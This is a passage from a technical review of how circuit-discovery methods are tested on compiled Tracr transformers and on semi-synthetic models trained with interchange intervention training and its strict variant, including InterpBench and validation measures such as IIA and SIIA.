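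The loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty, λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)², which pushes the share of removed edges, s, towards a target, t. The target rises during training.

Bhaskar and colleagues recovered both compiled circuits perfectly, but with different settings. For x-proportion, they trained for 720 steps with a target of 0.92. For reversal, they found the strength of the penalty tricky to set, since it was easy to prune too little or too much. They therefore trained for 6,000 steps with a target of 1.02, which the masks can never reach, so the pressure to remove edges continues. A run still took less than five minutes on one GPU.

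A researcher who knows the true circuit can easily see when the penalty is wrong, but on a trained model must judge it by faithfulness and size alone. The perfect result therefore shows that Edge Pruning can find these circuits at some settings, but not that a researcher who didn't know the circuits would have chosen those settings. The test also didn't cover the blending of clean and corrupted activations that Bhaskar and colleagues use on GPT-2 small. On the compiled models, they followed Conmy and colleagues in using zeros instead of corrupted activations.

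*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* reports a perfect score on four compiled programs: reversal, `frac_prevs`, sorting, and sorting by frequency. The method trains a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation as a combination of a few learned features, on examples where the model does the task and others where it does not. It then picks the heads with the most features that appear only when the model does the task.

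This result is weak evidence because the negative examples were built in a way that revealed the circuit. A compiled model does only one task, so no ordinary input switches its circuit off. The researchers instead altered the activations directly. They added noise to a query, key or value vector if its weight matrix was all zeros, and set the vector to zero if the matrix had non-zero entries, so the components set to zero were almost exactly those in the circuit. The paper also calls the task relatively simple. On three tasks in trained models, the same method scored between 0.821 and 0.945 on components when its settings were tuned to each task.

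More recently, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) used RASP programs to calibrate a method that estimates whether two models use the same algorithm. The method compares the models' internal representations and does not search for circuits. Sun and Toneva hard-coded six transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. They generated 100 variants of each, with different weights and architectures but the same algorithm. Their measure was high for models with the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. This test is more informative than a pass or fail because it checks whether the measure scores related programs between identical and unrelated ones.

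### Why a perfect score is easy to get

The `frac_prevs` model, in which 17 of the 27 edges outside the circuit touch an empty layer, shows why recovery is easy.

1. Ablating an edge out of an empty layer replaces 0 with 0, so the model's output stays exactly the same.
2. An edge into an empty layer does carry a signal. The layer's weights are all zero, however, so it ignores the signal and still writes zero.
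3. The other 10 edges join two working components, but the receiving component does not use what the sender writes. For example, MLP 1 writes `is_x`, while the output layer reads only the `frac_prevs` dimension. Corrupting the edge between them changes nothing.
4. Removing any of these 27 edges raises the distance from the correct output by zero or by too little to matter, so ACDC deletes them all at any practical positive threshold.
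5. The circuit edges have large effects. If zeros replace what MLP 1 sends to the value input of Attn 2, the model returns 0 everywhere, and on "a x b x" the distance rises from 0 to 0.78.

Deleting an inert edge also leaves the effects of the other edges unchanged, so the order in which ACDC tests the inert edges does not matter.

The other methods benefit in the same way. EAP scores an edge by multiplying an activation change by a gradient. The change is exactly zero for an edge out of an empty layer, and the gradient is exactly zero for an edge into one. In methods that learn masks, keeping an inert edge does not improve accuracy, so the size penalty alone pushes its mask to zero.

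GPT-2 small has no such gap between relevant and irrelevant edges. On the IOI task, Conmy and colleagues wanted ACDC to find the negative name movers, heads that lower the probability of the correct name, but it did so only at a very low threshold. At τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including some from heads outside the circuit found by hand. Lowering the threshold enough to catch weak parts of the circuit also added many edges that may not belong to it.

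### How recovery can still fail

Recovery fails when a circuit edge has no effect under the test, as with the position edges. The choice of prompts can also cause this. For example, if a researcher tests x-proportion with "a x" as the clean prompt and "b x" as the corrupted one, `is_x` is 0, 1 for both, so MLP 1 writes the same values and every edge in the circuit appears to have no effect. Averaging over many shuffled pairs mostly avoids this problem.

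Redundant components are harder to recover. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer toy model with two heads and an MLP block that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the heads' outputs. This is an OR gate, which returns 1 if either input is 1. On a prompt where both heads write 1, replacing x with zero still gives 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, so ACDC deletes the first head. Replacing y as well gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so ACDC keeps only the second head. HISP finds neither head because the ReLU's gradient is zero when both write 1. Subnetwork probing finds one head and several parts outside the circuit.

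A RASP program can also contain an OR gate, since an elementwise operation can compute any function of two variables. Neither x-proportion nor reversal has one, so the scores on these models don't measure this weakness. A prompt set would expose both of the gate's inputs if it included one prompt on which only the first head writes 1 and another on which only the second does, because removing the head that writes 1 would change the output from 1 to 0.

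Gradient-based methods can misjudge the effects of edges into attention heads. When the last head of the reversal model reads a letter, Tracr's scaling gives the selected token a score of 100 and the beginning-of-sequence token a score of 50. If a is the attention weight of the selected token, its gradient with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), here about e⁻⁵⁰ or 2 × 10⁻²². A gradient method would therefore underestimate the effects of the query and key edges by about twenty orders of magnitude, although zeroing those edges would break the model. The method could still get a perfect AUROC of 1.0, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, and these tiny values are larger than the exact zeros of inert edges unless they are rounded to zero.

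### What a perfect score establishes

A perfect score on a compiled model is mainly a check of the code. A mistake in building the graph, overwriting activations, computing the metric or applying the threshold can produce missing or extra edges. However, some mistakes affect the score only on certain models. Suppose a programmer swaps the labels of the query and key inputs. In `frac_prevs`, both inputs of Attn 2 read the position embedding, so the swap leaves the circuit unchanged and the score stays perfect. In the reversal model, the key reads positions and the query reads a variable that an MLP block computes, so the swap would lower the score.

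A perfect score also shows that the method detects a strong effect when no other signal interferes, but this test is too easy to separate good methods from poor ones. ACDC, a per-edge gradient score and Edge Pruning all recovered both compiled circuits under suitable settings. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues compared ACDC, EAP (also a per-edge gradient score) and Edge Pruning on circuits that left out 96.6% of the edges. With 200 examples, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Choosing at random between the two names gives 0.69. Bhaskar and colleagues designed Edge Pruning, so an independent comparison would carry more weight, but the differences are large and did not show up on the compiled models.

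Compiled models also do not test how a method handles a model with several usable circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small from 12 random starting points. The circuits were about equally faithful, but any two typically shared only 50–70% of the edges found in either. Some edges in the trained model seem to be interchangeable. In x-proportion and reversal, the answer key lists one circuit and everything else is inert, so no edges are interchangeable.

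Compiled transformers also do not test how a circuit discovery method handles overlap, since each variable has its own dimensions. Trained components can share directions in the residual stream, so a receiving component may pick up a little of many outputs. The method then has to decide which of these small effects belong to the circuit.

### Testing a method and developing one

In their paper on *TracrBench*, a public set of compiled programs, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue that compiled models are valid for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. They reason that compiled weights are sparser and simpler than those gradient descent is likely to produce, so a method that succeeds on them may not work on trained transformers. But a method that works on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so failure on a compiled model is evidence against the method.

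Conmy and colleagues' results support the first part. On compiled models, their methods did much better when they replaced activations with zeros than with corrupted activations, but the reverse was true on the tasks from trained language models. The table gives the edge AUROC for three of these tasks, measured against reference circuits found by hand.

| Task | ACDC, corrupted | ACDC, zero | Subnetwork probing, corrupted | Subnetwork probing, zero |
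|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python docstrings | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |

A developer who tuned ACDC on compiled models would have chosen zeros and lowered its score on all three tasks. The reference circuits may exaggerate the difference, since researchers found them mostly with corrupted or mean activations rather than zeros. However, a comparison on the docstring task that does not depend on the references also favors corrupted activations. With the same threshold and metric, ACDC with corrupted activations found a circuit of 98 edges with a KL divergence of 0.67 from the full model. With zeros it found a larger, less faithful circuit of 177 edges with a KL divergence of 3.35. Zeros generally gave better results on a task where the model must continue a repeated sequence.

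The second part of the argument is less secure, because a method that does well on trained models can fail on a compiled one. ACDC with corrupted activations scored 0.869 on IOI, a task tested on a trained model, but 0.200 on the compiled reversal model, although the reference circuit was probably at fault for the low score. The sparse autoencoder method is an exception for a different reason. It needs inputs on which the circuit is inactive, and a compiled model has none. A method may also use regularities of trained weights that compilation does not reproduce, so it could fail on compiled models and still be useful.

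When a method fails on a compiled transformer, researchers should first check that the answer key matches the ablation, that the prompts make every circuit edge matter, and that the method's output is in the same units as the key. If the failure persists, the method is missing large effects in a network with almost no competing signals. Unless the method relies on something that only trained networks have, the most likely explanations are a bug or a blind spot, such as an inability to detect OR gates. Either would probably affect its results on a language model too.

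It is also hard to keep testing separate from development. A researcher who changes a method after a failed test and runs the test again is using the compiled model for development. Bhaskar and colleagues did this to a small extent when they adjusted their settings for reversal. This does little harm when the change fixes a bug, but it is risky when the change is a choice, such as the type of ablation, that can improve results on compiled models and worsen them on trained ones.

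Thurnherr and Scheurer also consider their collection too small for development. Small size is a bigger problem for methods that learn from examples of known circuits, because they need many models similar to the ones they will eventually analyze. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes one such method. It uses compiled models only as templates for new transformers, which learn by gradient descent to follow the same circuits.

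## Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* so that networks could learn from data while respecting what researchers already know about the steps of a problem. The method was later used to teach a new transformer the circuit of a compiled model. An interchange intervention swaps activations between two inputs, normally to test whether a component holds a certain quantity. IIT makes these swaps during training and teaches the network to pass the test.

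### The models, the alignment and the loss

IIT needs two models and an alignment between them. The high-level model, H, is a small program or graph that specifies the intended steps. The low-level model, N, is the network trained to carry them out. The alignment, Π, maps each intermediate variable V in H to a set of activations in N, Π(V), which should hold the value of V after training. Researchers choose the alignment before training starts.

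Let IntInv(M, b, s, V) be the output of a model M on a base input b when V has the value it would take on a source input s. The IIT loss is

```
L_IIT  =  Σ   Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V),  IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )
         b,s
```

The sum runs over pairs of inputs b and s. Loss is an ordinary training loss, such as cross-entropy for categories or squared error for numbers. The term with H is the program's answer after the swap, which serves as the label, and the term with N is the network's answer after the matching swap. If the program has several intermediate variables, each has its own loss term, and training swaps one variable at a time.

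For example, suppose the high-level model is `frac_prevs`, and the alignment assigns the variable `is_x` to the first MLP block of a new transformer. Let the base input be "a x b x" and the source input "x x x b". On the source, `is_x` is 1, 1, 1, 0, so swapping these values into the program's run on the base makes it return the running averages 1, 1, 1, 3/4. IIT runs the transformer on "a x b x", replaces the first MLP block's output with its output on "x x x b", and trains the network to return the same numbers. Without the swap, the right answer for "a x b x" is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The network gets both answers right only if later components take `is_x` only from that block.

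The gradient of this loss flows back through both runs. At the swapped activation, it continues into the run on the source input and adjusts the weights that produced the activation. It also flows through the rest of the base run, so weights below the swap receive two updates, one from each input.

### Correct answers with the wrong internals

A network can give the right answer for every input and still not follow the program. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network for the logical AND of two inputs p and q, where 1 means true and 0 means false. One hidden unit computes A = 0.45p + 0.05q and another computes B = 0.05p + 0.5q. The network returns true if A + B exceeds 1. When p and q are both true, the sum is 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05. The largest sum on any other input is 0.55, so the network is always right.

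The alignment requires that A stand for p and B for q. When A takes its value from the input (true, false), which is 0.45, and B takes its value from (false, true), which is 0.5, p and q are both true in the program, so it returns true. But the network's sum is 0.95, so it returns false. On ordinary inputs, the sum exceeds the threshold only because each unit also depends slightly on the other unit's input.

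To measure how closely a network follows its program, Geiger and colleagues use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of aligned swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer. A fixed rule first turns the network's scores into an answer, for instance by picking the highest-scoring category. The AND network has 4 possible inputs, which form 16 ordered pairs, and swapping either of two variables for each pair gives 32 interventions. The network fails on 6 of them, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. A single training step on the failing combination above raised the IIA to 100%.

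That network's loss was still above zero afterwards because its scores were on the right side of the threshold but not at their ideal values. An IIT loss of exactly zero over all pairs guarantees that the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that every aligned swap has the same effect in both. This is because the loss is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, so it is zero only if every term is zero, and a term is zero only when the two outputs match.

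Training runs never meet this condition exactly. A training set of 20,000 inputs has 400 million ordered pairs, so researchers sample pairs, and they stop training when the loss is small. The guarantee also covers only the activations in the alignment, and this limit turned out to matter more for test models.

### What IIT did on larger networks

Geiger and colleagues tried IIT on an image task, a navigation task and a language task. The input in the image task is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training set leaves out certain digits in certain corners, and the test set includes those combinations. An image network with ordinary training got 99.1% of the training examples right and none of the test examples. With IIT, it got 93.9% of the test examples right, and its IIA on them was 94.9%.

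That result depended on extra swaps of activations between corners, for instance putting the representation of a bottom-left digit where a top-right one belonged. Geiger and colleagues added these swaps because the program reads a digit the same way in every corner. Without them, test accuracy fell to 0.09%, so the training labels and ordinary IIT swaps were not enough to produce the general solution.

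The language task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, shows more clearly that a network can behave correctly without using the intended mechanism. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained 12-layer transformer, with extra training examples derived from the program. BERT then solved the task perfectly, but its IIA was very low. Only IIT produced a network with near-perfect scores on both task accuracy and IIA.

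The results also depended on where the alignment placed each variable. In BERT, IIT worked almost perfectly when the variable was placed in layer 6 or later, but less well in the first few layers. In the image network, placing variables in layers near the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses IIT to forecast the blood sugar of people with type 1 diabetes, also warns that different alignments can give different results. The makers of a test model can pick a convenient alignment because they only need some network that follows the circuit, while a researcher who wants to improve a particular network has less freedom.

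### Components that IIT never tests

IIT swaps only the activations of components in the alignment. The other components can do anything that leaves the outputs correct, which Gupta and colleagues identified as IIT's main weakness for building test models. They illustrate this with the target function 3x + 2, and the numbers below show the same problem.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of four nodes. One node computes 3x and is aligned with the program's only intermediate variable. Two non-aligned nodes compute x and −x. The last node always writes 2. The output is 3x + x − x + 2 = 3x + 2, so the network is right on every input. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 4.

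| Node with its activation from the source | Sum | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3x (aligned) | 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 | 14 | 14 |
| x (non-aligned) | 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 | 8 | 5 |
| −x (non-aligned) | 3 + 1 − 4 + 2 | 2 | 5 |

Swapping the aligned node gives 14, as in the program, and the network also matches the program for every other pair of inputs. The IIT loss is zero and the IIA is 100%. But swapping the node that computes x changes the output from 5 to 8. IIT never makes this swap, so training does not discourage the change in output.

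As a test model, this network would have a wrong answer key, because the key lists the 3x node but leaves out x and −x. A method such as ACDC, which corrupts connections one at a time, would keep x because cutting it off moves the output by 3. The score would count this correct finding as a mistake.

Gupta and colleagues point out that in real networks, the aligned components may do only part of the computation that the program assigns to them, while other components do the rest. Ordinary training makes this likely, because a loss that rewards right answers sends gradients to every component that could help.

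### Strict interchange intervention training

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) also swaps the components outside the alignment and trains the network to ignore these swaps. Gupta and colleagues add a strictness loss for this purpose:

```
L_strict  =  Σ   Loss( y(b),  IntInv(N, b, s, W) )
            b,s
```

Here W is a component that is not aligned with any variable of the program, and y(b) is the correct output for the base input b. y(b) doesn't depend on the source input, because a component outside the circuit should not affect the output. In the 3x + 2 network, swapping x gives 8, but y(b) is 5, so with squared error this pair adds (8 − 5)² = 9 to the loss.

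A third loss, the behaviour loss, compares the correct output with the network's output when nothing is swapped. It keeps the network from fitting the two intervention losses at the expense of the task. Geiger and colleagues had already combined IIT with such a loss.

The full algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a base input b and a source input s from the training set.
2. Pick a variable V of the program at random. Run the program on b with V taken from s, without computing gradients. Run the network on b with the activations Π(V) taken from s. Compute the loss between the two outputs, multiply it by the IIT weight, and update the network's parameters.
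3. Pick a non-aligned component W at random. Run the network on b with W taken from s, compare the output with the correct answer for b, multiply by the strictness weight, and update the parameters again.
4. Run the network on b with no swap, compare the output with the correct answer, multiply by the behaviour weight, and update the parameters a third time.

A network can lower the strictness loss in two ways. A non-aligned component can write the same vector for every input, or the later components can ignore what it writes. Neither requires zero weights, which the empty layers of a compiled model have.

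The strictness loss, like any interchange intervention, misses a component that always writes the same value. In the 3x + 2 network, it misses the node that writes 2, although setting that node to zero would change the answer for x = 1 from 5 to 3. The loss also covers only inputs from the training distribution, and a component that is constant on those inputs may vary on others.

### From a compiled program to a trained model

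Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to make InterpBench, a public collection of 86 semi-synthetic transformers, meaning transformers trained by gradient descent to follow a chosen circuit. For 85 of them, the high-level model is a transformer that Tracr compiled from a RASP program. The other performs a version of the IOI task. Gupta and colleagues evaluate the IOI model and 16 of the Tracr-based models, which they call the main ones.

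The trained transformer has the same number of layers as the compiled one but more attention heads. Compiled models usually have one or two heads per layer. Gupta and colleagues used up to four so that some heads could lie outside the circuit, and they halved the dimension of each head. The width of the residual stream is the head dimension times the number of heads, and each MLP block is four times as wide.

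The alignment maps each MLP block of the compiled model to the MLP block in the same layer of the new model, and each head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. Because the choice is random, a head's position within its layer doesn't indicate whether it belongs to the circuit.

In `frac_prevs`, for example, only MLP 1 and Attn 2 compute anything. A two-layer transformer with four heads per layer has eight heads and two MLP blocks. If the alignment covers only the two components that compute something, the other eight are non-aligned, and the strictness loss applies to them. Five of these eight are in the places of the compiled model's empty layers, where a discovery method previously had only zeros to reject.

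SIIT fixes the circuit at the level of whole heads. The compiled program determines whether a variable enters a head through its query, key or value, but training does not constrain this, so the new head can use the three inputs differently as long as its output has the right effect. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a head as part of the circuit if any of its three inputs is. This removes some detail from the five edges of the known `frac_prevs` circuit, such as the distinction between reading positions through the query and through the key.

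The training settings for the 16 main models were as follows.

- The training set had 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, depending on the task, and the validation set was a fifth of that size. The compiled model supplied the correct outputs.
- The loss function was cross-entropy for tasks with categorical outputs and mean squared error for tasks with numerical ones.
- The optimiser was Adam, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 512.
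- The IIT and behaviour weights were 1. The strictness weight was between 0.4 and 10.
- Training stopped when both IIA and its strict counterpart, SIIA, reached 100% on the validation set. SIIA is the share of swaps of non-aligned components after which the network's output stays the same.

Training usually took between one and eight hours on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. Meeting the training targets does not guarantee that the resulting models pass other checks.

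The stopping rule is based on the model's answers rather than the scores used in the losses. For a categorical task, a swap can shift the scores of all the categories without changing which one is highest. Such a model counts as 100% strict even though its non-aligned components still have small effects, which a discovery method that measures scores can detect.

### Training a circuit that no compiler produced

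The IOI model shows that SIIT does not depend on Tracr. Gupta and colleagues wrote its high-level model by hand, simplifying the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. In the high-level model, one head checks whether a name occurs twice and returns the position of its first occurrence, or −1 if no name repeats. Another head copies the repeated name and passes it to the name mover, which raises the logits of all other names.

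The low-level model has six layers with four heads each, a residual stream of 64 dimensions and heads of 16 dimensions. The alignment is coarser than for the Tracr tasks, because each step of the circuit corresponds to an entire layer. SIIT trains each layer as a whole to follow its step but does not determine what each head contributes, so the ground truth for this model covers layers but not individual heads.

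The model needs a loss on every token because it is meant to predict text. Gupta and colleagues applied the IIT and strictness losses to the last token, where the model must choose a name, and cross-entropy to all the others. They gave the intervention losses ten times the weight of the rest in the final average. Writing the circuit by hand is useful for making test models in general, since few circuits in language models correspond to a short RASP program. A researcher who can write a circuit as a small graph can try to train a transformer to follow it.

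### Sensitivity to the strictness weight and the seed

If the strictness weight is too low, the network keeps using components outside the circuit, while too high a weight reduces the pressure to put the right quantities into the aligned components. Gupta and colleagues varied the weight on four randomly chosen tasks, with at most ten passes through the training data and the other two weights fixed at 1, and got the best average results at 0.5. As expected, lower values reduced SIIA and higher values reduced IIA. The test measures fell by up to 20% at lower weights and by at most 10% at higher ones, so it's safer to err towards a high weight.

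The best weight for one task can be far from the average. Nine of the 16 main models used a weight of 0.4, one used 0.5 and five used 1. The model for `frac_prevs` needed 10, the strongest pressure to keep other components out, although its program was the simplest of the earlier examples. This may be because its output is a number rather than a category, so small disturbances matter more. However, the model for `pair_balance` also outputs a number and needed only 0.4.

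A further experiment trained models on seven tasks, with ten random seeds per task, for 20 passes through the data. The standard deviation across seeds, averaged over the tasks, was about 8 percentage points for SIIA, 9 for IIA and 7 for plain accuracy. Results barely changed between seeds on some tasks but varied widely on others, and no measure was consistently the least stable. Some runs had not reached 100% when they ended, so part of the spread probably reflects slow training rather than permanent failure. Still, anyone training a new test model should expect to tune the weight for each task and try several seeds.

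### The revised recipe

The later InterpBench models used a different version of SIIT. Most of the changes came from Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found parts of the original procedure unsatisfactory when they tried to train several circuits into one transformer. They describe the changes in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*.

Their first concern was that training makes three separate updates, each following the gradient of a different loss. Training therefore moves back and forth between three goals instead of towards a point that satisfies all of them. Gupta and colleagues had tried adding the three losses and making one update, but got worse results, and Anders reproduced that finding with the standard optimiser settings.

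He suspected that the optimiser's memory was the cause. Adam scales each weight's step by a running average of recent squared gradients, and the parameter β₂ sets how far back the average reaches. It covers roughly the last 1,000 updates at the usual value of 0.999, and roughly the last ten at 0.9. Training on the summed loss converged with β₂ at 0.9, which supports his suspicion but doesn't establish why the shorter memory helps.

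The other main change is to which non-aligned components the strictness loss swaps. The original algorithm swaps one at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso describe how a network might get around this with backup behaviour like that of the name movers in GPT-2 small. If a layer has two heads outside the circuit, at least one is always intact. A later MLP block could compare their outputs and discard whichever is inconsistent with the rest of the network. The two heads would then contribute to the answer without raising the strictness loss.

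The revised recipe swaps each non-aligned component with probability one half, independently of the others. For two heads, training swaps both in a quarter of cases, one in half, and neither in the remaining quarter, so the network can no longer rely on an intact backup.

Extending the illustrative 3x + 2 network shows why the subsets have to be random. Suppose three non-aligned nodes each compute x, three others compute −x, and a later layer adds the median of each group to the total. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, the output is 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5.

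- Swapping any single node changes one value in a group of three. The median stays the same, so the output is still 5 and the original strictness loss is zero.
- Swapping all six nodes gives medians of 4 and −4. They cancel, so the output is again 5.
- Swapping two of the nodes that compute x gives medians of 4 and −1, so the output is 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8, and the loss detects the hidden dependence.

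If each node is swapped independently with probability one half, each group has a majority of swapped nodes half of the time. The output is wrong when exactly one group has such a majority, which also happens half of the time. Training with independent swaps would therefore penalise this network on about half of input pairs, whereas training with only single swaps or complete swaps would never penalise it.

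Anders and Garriga-Alonso speculate that backup behaviour could arise under SIIT, but don't report finding it in a model trained with the original algorithm. The change is still sensible, because trained language models do have backup components.

Their recipe also includes three smaller changes. The learning rate falls linearly from 0.001 to 0.0002 during training. The behaviour weight is 0.4 instead of 1, the same as the strictness weight. Both terms reward the right answer, but the behaviour loss encourages the network to use all its components, while the strictness loss discourages this. Anders gave them equal weight and kept the IIT weight at 1, because he considered matching the program the hardest part. The check for 100% IIA now tests every aligned component in turn and averages the results. Previously, each validation batch tested only one component, so a model could have met the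 stopping rule while another component was still slightly off.

In their later models, Gupta and colleagues use the summed loss, which they credit to Anders and Garriga-Alonso, along with independent swaps and a falling learning rate. They trained 69 more models this way, 10 on new programs of their own and 59 on programs from TracrBench. They tried other loss weights and trained for up to 3,000 passes through the data. The table compares the two versions.

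| Setting | 16 main models | 69 later models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates per batch | three, one for each loss | one, on the summed loss |
| Non-aligned components swapped | one at a time | each with probability 1/2 |
| Adam's β₂ | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 throughout | from 0.001 down to 0.0002 |
| IIA and SIIA reached | 100% on validation data | mostly just under 100% |

As the last row shows, most of the later models fall short of 100% on IIA, SIIA or both, usually by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The model that counts how often each token occurs does worse than most, with an IIA of 99.919% and an SIIA of 99.623%, so roughly one swap in 265 of components outside its circuit still changes the answer. These errors are too rare to matter for most comparisons of discovery methods, but they mean the circuits are not exact in the way a compiled circuit is. The slightly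 lower scores do not make the later models worse test models, because these models had to withstand combinations of swaps that were not used in training the main 16.

### Repeating the procedure elsewhere

InterpBench is good evidence that SIIT can produce the intended kind of model, but a finished collection does not show how often training fails. Other groups have since used the method, and their results give some idea of the failure rate.

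*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied SIIT to 30 candidate programs from TracrBench and kept the 8 that passed its reconstruction check. InterpBench already contained 59 programs from the same source, so the new candidates may have been harder than average. Some of the other 22 might also have passed with different settings or longer training. Even so, SIIT doesn't automatically turn every compiled program into a trained model. The programs that have semi-synthetic models are therefore weighted towards those that gradient descent can learn under SIIT's constraints.

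The computation SIIT needs is another limit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods across several models and tasks, includes a newly trained IOI model to provide at least one known circuit for computing precision and recall. *MIB* closely followed Gupta and colleagues and used the same size of transformer, with six layers, four heads per layer and 64 dimensions. After a search for good loss weights, the model was trained on prompts of varying lengths. The final run took 70 hours on an NVIDIA H100, a much faster GPU than the one that trained the InterpBench models in one to eight hours. The model is tiny for a language model, and GPT-2 small has six times as many heads. If the computation needed rises this steeply with the difficulty of the task, SIIT will be hard to apply to models large enough to do many things at once.

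## Checking that the built-in circuit is the one the model uses

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) stops when a transformer passes the same kind of swap tests it was trained on. Every score later computed on the model treats the chosen circuit as the right answer, so the circuit also needs checks that the training did not optimise. The simplest check is whether the finished model does its task. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* discarded 21 of its newly trained models because they failed this check, and also left out one of the released InterpBench models because it was defective.

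Right answers alone do not show that a model follows its circuit, so Gupta and colleagues also measured what happens inside the models.

### Four measures

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) covers the components inside the circuit, and its strict counterpart (SIIA) covers those outside it. As before, H is the program, N is the network, Π(V) is the component aligned with the variable V, and W is a component aligned with no variable. IntInv(M, b, s, V) is the output of M on the base input b when V takes the value it has on the source input s.

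```
IIA   =  share of (b, s, V) with  IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) = IntInv(H, b, s, V)
SIIA  =  share of (b, s, W) with  IntInv(N, b, s, W)    = N(b)
```

Neither IIA nor SIIA means much without the other. A network that returns the same answer for every input has an SIIA of 100%, since no swap can change its answer, but its IIA is low. The 3x + 2 network with hidden x and −x nodes has an IIA of 100%, but its SIIA is about a third, because the node that always writes 2 is the only one outside the circuit that can be swapped without changing the answer.

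The node effect looks at one component at a time, whether or not it belongs to the circuit:

```
effect(V)  =  share of (b, s) with  IntInv(N, b, s, V) ≠ y(b)
```

Here y(b) is the correct output for b. Gupta and colleagues count a numerical output as changed only if it differs by 0.05 or more. If the model answers every input correctly, the average effect of the components outside the circuit is 1 − SIIA.

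A component's effect depends on how often two random inputs differ in the variable it carries, so an essential component can have an effect well below 1. In `frac_prevs`, for example, swapping the first MLP block's output on "a x b x" for its output on "b x a x" changes nothing, because the x's are in the same places.

The node effect also ignores any change that leaves the highest-scoring category in place. For categorical tasks, Gupta and colleagues therefore use a finer measure, the normalised KL divergence:

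```
         KL( IntInv(N, b, s, V), y(b) )  −  KL( N(b), y(b) )
d(V)  =  ---------------------------------------------------
              KL( N(s), y(b) )  −  KL( N(b), y(b) )
```

The numerator is the harm from swapping one component, and the denominator is the harm from replacing the whole input. A value of 0 means the swap does no harm, and 1 means it does as much harm as running the model on the wrong input. Suppose the model gives the correct category a probability of 0.9 on b and 0.01 on s, and a swap lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5. With a single correct category, each divergence is the negative logarithm of that category's probability, so d = (0.69 − 0.11)/(4.61 − 0.11), or about 0.13. The node effect would be 0 if the correct category still had the highest score.

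### Compiled, IIT and SIIT models compared

To test whether the strictness loss is necessary, Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of models on the 16 main tasks with the strictness weight set to zero, which is ordinary interchange intervention training (IIT). They compared the node effects of these models, the SIIT models and the compiled originals.

In the compiled and SIIT models, components outside the circuit had little effect. In the IIT models, several had large effects, although the aligned components behaved as the program required. These networks had learned to do part of the task outside the circuit. The normalised KL divergence ranked the three kinds of model in the same order on five randomly chosen categorical tasks. It varied more between tasks, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to training the models for accuracy rather than for a particular distribution over categories.

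In the SIIT models, the circuit is cleanly separated from the rest of the model. On 11 of the 16 tasks, every circuit component had an effect of 1.00. The median effect outside the circuit was 0.00 on every task, and the largest effect there was 0.09, in the `frac_prevs` model. This is surprising because that model's training was supposed to continue until SIIA reached 100% on the validation data. The test may have used different inputs or a stricter tolerance.

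In the InterpBench model for indirect object identification (IOI), the effects were at least 0.48 inside the circuit and at most 0.001 outside it. GPT-2 small has no such separation on the same task. On 10,000 IOI sentences, the components in its hand-found circuit had an average effect of 0.028, compared with 0.009 for the heads outside it. The MLP block in the first layer, which the original analysis did not study, had an effect of 0.999.

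### Ablations that the training did not use

The models were trained with interchange interventions, so they should at least do well on them. Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurements with mean ablation and zero ablation.

Mean ablation of single components agreed with the swaps. Effects outside the circuit were again small, at most 0.09. Circuit components had smaller effects than under swaps, at most 0.80 on the 16 tasks, but these were still well above the effects outside the circuit on nearly every task.

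Zero ablation gave a different result. On 8 of the 16 tasks, at least one component outside the circuit had a measurable effect. The worst was case 4, whose model computes `pair_balance`, the share of opening parentheses minus the share of closing ones. The median effect outside its circuit was 0.75, and the largest was 1.00.

Gupta and colleagues also ablated everything outside the circuit at once and measured how often the model still gave the right output. The table shows seven of the tasks.

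| Task | Largest effect outside the circuit, swaps | Largest effect outside the circuit, zeros | Accuracy with the circuit only, means | Accuracy with the circuit only, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` (case 3) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| `pair_balance` (case 4) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Return the input unchanged (case 8) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Remove repeated neighbours (case 19) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 82.9% | 52.7% |
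| Detect spam keywords (case 20) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Repeat tokens incrementally (case 26) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
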